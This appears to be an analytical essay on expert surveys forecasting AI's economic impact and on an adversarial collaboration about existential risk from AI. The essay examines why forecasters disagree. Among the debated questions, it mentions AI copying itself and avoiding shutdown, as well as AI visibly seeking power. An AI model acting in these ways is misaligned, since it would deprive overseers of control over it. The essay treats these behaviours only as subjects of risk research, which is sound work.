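Published forecasts give this view some support. Estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham points out in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that two of the best-known low forecasts effectively assume that AI won't improve. In a model from Epoch AI, by contrast, AI automates all work by 2034, and the world economy has grown tenfold by then. People who make such different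 assumptions about AI could disagree about growth even if they agreed completely about economics.

Cunningham and the survey may both be right, because they describe different people. Three quarters of the economists in the survey gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or less. The experts also expected it to lower participation in 2050 by only about four points on average. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, a four-point effect would typically put their forecasts only two points from the average, less than half of the 4.9 points that came from disagreement within scenarios.

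The survey's result therefore depends on its respondents expecting even very capable AI to change the economy only moderately. If they expected such AI to end most paid work, disagreement about whether it was coming would matter far more. Cunningham found similar views on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people expected rapid AI progress and little change in the economy.

### How well the survey result holds up

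As with LEAP's risk forecasts, two experts who both assume rapid progress until 2030 can still imagine very different AI in 2050. In the calculation, the resulting disagreement would count as disagreement about the economy. This may partly explain why the typical disagreement within scenarios grew from about 1.5 points for participation in 2030 to 4.9 points for 2050.

The 2030 forecasts have the opposite problem. They were for participation at the beginning of that year, months before the date the scenarios describe, so AI that had only just become capable enough would have had no time to affect jobs. It would be better to ask forecasters about employment in 2035 and tell them what AI can do in both 2030 and 2035.

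The analysis also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about which of those two was more likely. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Merging the scenarios probably doesn't change the result much, because the median economist expected similar growth up to 2030 in both: 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Moving 30 percentage points of probability between the two would change an overall forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points, while disagreement within scenarios was typically about 0.6 points.

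Dropping inconsistent answers may also hide some of the disagreement about AI. For participation in 2050, the researchers excluded 24% of the AI experts' answers and 8% of the economists'.

The biggest limitation for judging expert optimism is that economic effects don't show how well society can cope. Labor force participation could fall because people lose their jobs and get no help, or because the country is richer and they can retire early. High growth wouldn't show whether hospitals could withstand cyberattacks.

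Economic forecasts also include assumptions about policy. Economists thought a job guarantee would raise labour force participation in 2030 by up to two percentage points, while a basic income would lower it by two. The difference between those policies is larger than the 2.2 points separating the slow and rapid scenarios that year. Two economists could therefore agree about AI and how labour markets work, but expect different participation because they expect different laws. Karger and colleagues asked how likely each policy was, but only up to the end of 2026, so the survey doesn't show what people assumed about later years.

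### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagreed about catastrophic risk worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

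The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

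The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they moved so little. Academics often resist changing their minds too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, while 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

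Some of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their risk estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which made them more optimistic about society's response.

### Ranking the questions that divide people

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute ranked them using two measures.

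A question's value of information is how much its answer would change one person's belief, on average. For example, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures to illustrate a question about 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In each group, half or more of the participants had a question at least this informative.

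The value of discrimination is how much the answer would change the gap between two people, on average. Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic consider whether safety testers will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. These figures are invented:

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk now | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 50% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
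| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 24 points | 29.5 points | 14.5 points |

The average of their two probabilities for the finding is 30%, so the expected gap afterwards is 0.3 × 29.5 + 0.7 × 14.5, or 19 points. Answering the question should narrow the gap by five points, mainly because the concerned person would worry less if testers found nothing.

It can do this only because the two people disagree about what testers will find. The estimate a consistent forecaster expects, on average, to hold after learning the answer must equal their estimate now. If both people thought a finding equally likely, the expected gap between them would be at least 24 points, whatever they thought the finding would mean.

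One of the real project's best questions for bringing the groups together was very similar. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The project's other short-term questions also explained little of the disagreement. This is less surprising because experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction. When both sides expect the same events, seeing those events happen can't be expected to bring them closer.

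The two groups were also unsure about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about deadly new technologies and AI systems that visibly try to gain power. Many popular topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, did little to change either group's estimates. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds, perhaps because that would suggest important new evidence.

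Better questions may exist. A later project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found that questions based on interviews with experts were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

### What the two sides expected from AI and from people

The two groups agreed about one major capability forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450.

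Capability still explains part of this gap, because the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to far surpass people in every relevant area. Some thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require humans. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

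Some of these differences reflected broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. They also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

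The groups were much closer on a question about the next 1,000 years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Because this question covered a wider range of harms as well as a longer period, we can't tell how much of the original gap was about timing. But the answers show that someone with a very low risk estimate for 2100 can be quite pessimistic about AI in the long run.

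The Forecasting Research Institute identified society's response as one reason for the disagreement but didn't measure how much of the gap it explained. A follow-up could ask both groups to assume that AI far surpasses people by 2045, then estimate the risk with a strong response from governments and companies and with a weak one. If the sceptics' estimates rose close to the concerned group's in both cases, their original optimism came from expecting slower progress, a better response or both. Asking both groups how likely a strong response is by 2045 would then show how much they disagree about how society will respond.
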